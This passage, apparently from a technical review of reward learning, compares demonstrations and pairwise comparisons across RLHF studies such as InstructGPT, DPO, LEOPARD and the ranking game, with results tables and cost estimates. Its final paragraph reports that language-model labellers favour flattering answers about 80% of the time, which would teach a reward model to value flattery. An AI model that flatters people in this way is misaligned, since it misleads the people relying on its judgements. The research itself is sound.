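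| Dataset and base model | Bradley–Terry, whole pairs | AVA, whole pairs | AVA, preferred answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-2 | 70.0% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Harmlessness, BART | 69.0% | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-2 | 69.4% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| Helpfulness, BART | 67.6% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 59.3% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Summaries, BART | 59.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% |

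The results in the last column are surprising if taken at face value. A model trained without rejected answers beat an ordinary reward model in five of six cases, including one of the two for summaries, a task on which imitation had done badly in 2021.

However, in five of the six cases, the preferred-only version has the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as a variant that still used the rejected answers in part of its training. Two other variants also match each other exactly in five cases. Separate training runs very rarely agree this closely, so the table may contain copying errors. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone treats it as evidence against the earlier result.

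### Assistants trained on demonstrations and then comparisons

The best-known evidence for comparisons comes from whole systems. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier use of the InstructGPT recipe to summarize Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, including ones from the current policy, the initial policy and other models, and the original human-written ones. Askell and colleagues describe the improvement over imitation as dramatic and cite it as a reason for running their own experiment.

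For InstructGPT, contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and produced about 33,000 rankings, which contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers considered InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's and that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more reliably. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also trained a reward model on comparisons and then used reinforcement learning.

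These systems show that the full method works, but not how much of the improvement is due to the pairwise comparisons. GPT-3 was trained with neither demonstrations nor pairwise comparisons, so measuring InstructGPT against it tests the effect of both together. Measuring the final policy against one trained only on demonstrations would be better, but the two would still differ in several ways. The final policy took more human labour, its labellers judged answers the models had written and so gave feedback on the models' own mistakes, and reinforcement learning trained it on further prompts.

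A fair experiment would spend the same number of hours on each kind of evidence and optimise the policy the same way. For demonstrations, this would mean inferring a reward and then training the policy on it. PARED did this and improved on supervised fine-tuning without any human comparisons.

### When judging is simpler than answering

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using the same set of comparisons. The offline approach, such as DPO, trains the policy directly on them. The online approach trains a reward model on them, then uses it to score new answers from the policy. Researchers have repeatedly found that the online approach works better.

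This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling answers from the policy adds none.

The two approaches provably give the same policy if the policies and the reward models can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The offline approach treats the policy itself as a reward model, with the log-probability of an answer as its score, and fits these scores to the comparisons. The online approach first fits a reward r to the comparisons, then finds the best policy under r, with a bonus for varied answers. As in the derivation of DPO, that policy's log-probabilities equal r minus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so fitting r is equivalent to fitting the policy directly.

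A related theorem concerns demonstrations. An algorithm called SPIN treats each demonstration as preferred and the policy's own answer as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a linear loss, this changes the policy in exactly the same way on average as supervised fine-tuning. The presumed negatives contribute

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters and the sums run over all answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing down on answers in proportion to how often the policy gives them has no average effect. A separate reward model still needs those negatives, because its scores have no fixed total.

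To find out why the online approach performs better in practice, the team trained Pythia models, a series of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO as the optimiser in both approaches, and trained the reward models on the same data and from the same starting point as the offline policies. They report evidence that none of three explanations fully explains the advantage: that online training keeps the policy closer to its starting point, that fresh samples make optimisation easier, or that reward models can learn from a wider range of data than policies can.

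They favour the explanation that, for many tasks, a rule for judging answers is simpler than a rule for producing them. Suppose there are 20 prompts with two possible answers each. About a million policies give one fixed answer to each prompt, and choosing among them takes about 20 yes-or-no facts. If there are only 1,000 simple rules for judging, each with one best policy, choosing a rule takes only about 10 such facts. Reinforcement learning then turns the chosen rule into a policy, so the developer never has to consider the roughly 999,000 policies that aren't best under any simple rule. This can work even when the reward model is as large as the policy, as long as training finds simple rules more easily than complicated ones.

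Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the other factors are hard to rule out, and say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation. The explanation also predicts little benefit on some tasks. For example, a model has to know the year the Berlin Wall fell whether it is answering the question or judging if 1989 is correct. By contrast, judging whether a summary is clear is probably much easier than writing a clear one.

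If they are right, some of the benefit credited to comparisons in RLHF comes from using a separate judge. They note that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations, so a judge inferred from demonstrations could provide part of the same benefit.

### Ranking demonstrations above the learner's attempts

One way to use both kinds of evidence is to turn demonstrations into rankings. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, do this with an algorithm called LEOPARD, which also accepts examples of bad behaviour. It works as follows:

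1. A teacher supplies good demonstrations, bad ones or both, and may rank them. The learner, usually called the agent, starts by acting at random.
2. The teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour.
3. A reward model learns to rank every good demonstration above all the agent's recorded attempts, every attempt above the bad demonstrations, and the preferred clip in each pair above the other.
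4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on this reward. Its new attempts join the record, and the process returns to step 2.

For each item τ that ranks above something else, step 3 tries to maximise

exp( βR(τ) ) / ( exp( βR(τ) ) + Σ exp( βR(τ′) ) )

where R is the learned reward, the sum covers everything ranked below τ, and β measures how reliable that kind of feedback is. For a comparison, the sum has one term and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, it covers all the agent's attempts so far, which avoids having to consider every possible behaviour. The attempts are still presumed negatives, even if the agent comes to match the demonstrator.

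Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks. A trained agent supplied the good demonstrations, and a program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some noise. Mixed conditions split the feedback budget between types, so adding one type meant having less of another. The table gives the final true reward, averaged over 16 runs, where higher is better. For Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner) and Ant (a four-legged one), most averages have standard errors of 300 to 600.

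| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

The contribution of demonstrations is clearest in Cliff Walking, where the agent has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. The agent has 250 steps and loses 1 point on each until it reaches the goal, where it earns 5 points per step. It loses 100 points if it falls. An agent that never falls and never reaches the goal therefore scores −250. Agents trained on comparisons alone averaged −252, so they had evidently learned to avoid the cliff but not to reach the goal, even though the simulated teacher preferred clips closer to the goal.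 Adding one or two demonstrations that reached the goal was enough to change this result.

Replacing half the comparisons with good demonstrations raised the average on all four tasks, though on Half Cheetah and Lunar Lander the gain was within the noise. Replacing half the good demonstrations with comparisons had no consistent effect.

Replacing half the good demonstrations with bad ones did the most harm, lowering the average score from 3,000 to 754 on Ant and from 5,020 to 2,870 on Half Cheetah. The bad demonstrations came from agents trained to score as low as possible, so they were much worse than near misses and showed very little about the difference between a good run and a mediocre one. On Cliff Walking, where bad demonstrations seemed to help, the team had to drop the assumption that the agent's attempts were better than the bad demonstrations, because a new agent can easily be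 just as bad.

They also tried the usual order, training a reward model on demonstrations and then on comparisons. The next table gives the best of four settings for this method and for the same method without the comparisons.

| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
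| LEOPARD with both at once | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

Adding comparisons as a second stage made the results worse on all four tasks. The Cliff Walking score of 1 excludes 7 of the 16 runs, which did extremely badly. The results were worse partly because this condition had half as many demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also point out that a reward model can forget what it learned from demonstrations while it trains on comparisons, which LEOPARD avoids by training on both kinds of data throughout. InstructGPT is less exposed to this problem because its demonstrations train the policy, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to what it learned from them.

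### The ranking game

Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, had earlier turned demonstrations into rankings with a simpler loss. In each round, they record the agent's behaviour, rank the expert's behaviour above it, add any other rankings they have, refit the reward and train the agent on it. The reward model aims for a score of 0 on the lower-ranked behaviour in each pair and a fixed score k on the higher one. It minimises the average of

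R² on the lower behaviour, plus (R − k)² on the higher.

If the only rankings place the expert above the agent, we can work out the best score for any situation. Suppose the expert is in that situation a share p of the time and the agent a share q. Setting the derivative of qR² + p(R − k)² to zero gives

R = k p / (p + q).

This is k times the score of the best discriminator. With demonstrations alone, the method therefore has the same weaknesses as adversarial imitation.

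Adding rankings of mediocre attempts can let the agent earn more reward as it improves, long before it behaves like the expert. If three attempts are ranked from worst to best, the middle one has a target of k against the worst and 0 against the best, so its best-fitting score is k/2. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that extra rankings can also shrink the gap in reward between the agent and the expert, which weakens their guarantee that the agent will end up performing nearly as well.

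In their main tests, the agent had one recording of an expert's positions, without its actions. The team generated extra rankings automatically by blending the agent's behaviour with the expert's. Some version of the method came first on four of the five movement tasks in their table. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, the method reached 97% of the expert's score, compared with 78% for the best earlier method.

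Demonstrations were not enough for two other tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robotic hand. Every method that relied only on expert demonstrations failed, including the ranking game with automatic rankings. The ranking game succeeded once the team added a ranking of ten imperfect attempts. T-REX, which learned only from rankings, didn't reach the expert's level, although its rankings included the expert.

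This is the clearest case here of two signals together achieving what neither achieved alone. But the ten attempts came from an agent that was learning from the true reward, which also supplied the ranking. The attempts may have shown the new agent useful intermediate steps that a person could not have pointed out by ranking the new agent's own early failures. On the door task, the method still worked with noise in 60% of these rankings, presumably because the expert recording kept the learned reward roughly correct.

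Adding comparisons helped to train good policies, but Sikchi and colleagues also report that the learned rewards were not robust enough to reuse.

### Fitting both kinds of evidence at once

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, don't rank demonstrations against particular attempts. They look for a single reward that explains both datasets, by maximising

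w × (log-probability of the demonstrations) + (log-probability of the comparisons).

The first part uses the best KL-penalised policy for the current reward, so a reward scores well if a policy trained on it would produce the demonstrations. The second part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and w sets the balance between the two. With w = 0, reward learning doesn't use the demonstrations and the method becomes standard RLHF.

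The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and improving the reward's fit to the data. This takes more computation than training in separate stages. Li and colleagues report large gains over existing methods for language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is scarce or poor. Askell and colleagues had already found a simpler mixture useful when pre-training preference models on public data. They trained the model to imitate the better response in each pair as well as score it higher.

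Demonstrations can resolve ambiguities that remain after comparisons. In the earlier example of confounded features, 88 of 100 people preferred B (long and right) to D (short and wrong). This fixed only the sum of the weights on accuracy and length. Suppose we add 100 demonstrations that all give the right year, and count both datasets equally. The starting policy gives all four answers equally often, and β = 1.

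| Demonstrations | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 50 short, 50 long | 2.9 | −0.2 | 96% |
| 12 short, 88 long | 2.3 | 1.3 | 73% |
| All long | 2.1 | 2.1 | 50% |

When the writers vary the length of their answers, the joint fit correctly gives nearly all the weight to accuracy. When they always write long answers, the reward model learns that habit from the demonstrations, and the joint fit can't distinguish the short right answer from the long wrong one. If people had also compared A with C, adding these demonstrations would have moved the model away from the correct answer.

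The joint fit also predicts that 93–99% of labellers prefer B to D, when only 88% did. None of the writers gave a wrong year, but 12% of the labellers chose one, and a single noise level can't describe both groups. LEOPARD allows a different β for each kind of feedback, although researchers still have to choose the values.

### The cost of an improvement

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence is easier to obtain. Sikchi and colleagues say that comparisons are typically much easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but that a complicated reward requires a great many comparisons. Li and colleagues say that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in large amounts, but that high-quality human feedback is often more difficult and expensive to obtain.

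LEOPARD's results can be used to estimate roughly how many comparisons one demonstration replaces. On Half Cheetah, 8 demonstrations did about as well as 512 comparisons, so each demonstration replaced about 64. At that ratio, collecting comparisons would take less time only if a demonstration took more than 64 times as long to produce as a comparison, or about 11 minutes if a comparison takes ten seconds. On Ant, 8 demonstrations beat 1,024 comparisons, so each replaced more than 128. These ratios come from simulated movement tasks in which the expert and the labeller both know the true reward, so they are probably a poor guide to the effort needed to improve an assistant.

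For text, rankings reduce the effort per comparison, but a ranking of nine answers gives less information than 36 separate comparisons because many of its pairs follow from the others. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking contains at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no judgements.

Existing public data can also replace some paid labels. Askell and colleagues first trained preference models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using signs of quality such as votes and reverted vandalism. This significantly improved the results of a 52-billion-parameter model that was then trained on only 500 or 5,000 pairs for the target task. Models with fewer than about a billion parameters gained nothing with 500 pairs.

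In this first stage, labels worked better than rankings. When the team split each public comparison into two separate judgements, that the winner was good and that the loser was bad, later accuracy was 5% higher with 500 target pairs and 2% higher with 5,000. They think a detailed ranking from one website can conflict with the ranking needed for the target task, so the model has to unlearn it. They also tried pairing human-written text with a model's imitation of it, which needs no labels. This transferred better to summaries and HellaSwag but gave mixed results on the ethics questions, possibly because only the first two contain model-written text.

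Comparisons labelled by AI models are cheaper still, but the returns from adding more diminish rapidly. If an AI label cost a hundredth as much as a human one, a developer could buy a million AI-labelled comparisons for the price of 10,000 human-labelled ones. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, this would raise the ceiling on improvement by only 37%, measured by the AI labeller's own standard.

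People and language models may judge answers by different standards, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment with flattery showed. If a labeller picks the flattering version of an answer 80% of the time, roughly as the language models did, the Bradley–Terry model assigns flattery a reward of about 1.4. The people's choices imply a reward near 0. Collecting more labels from the same labeller would make the estimate of 1.4 more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.
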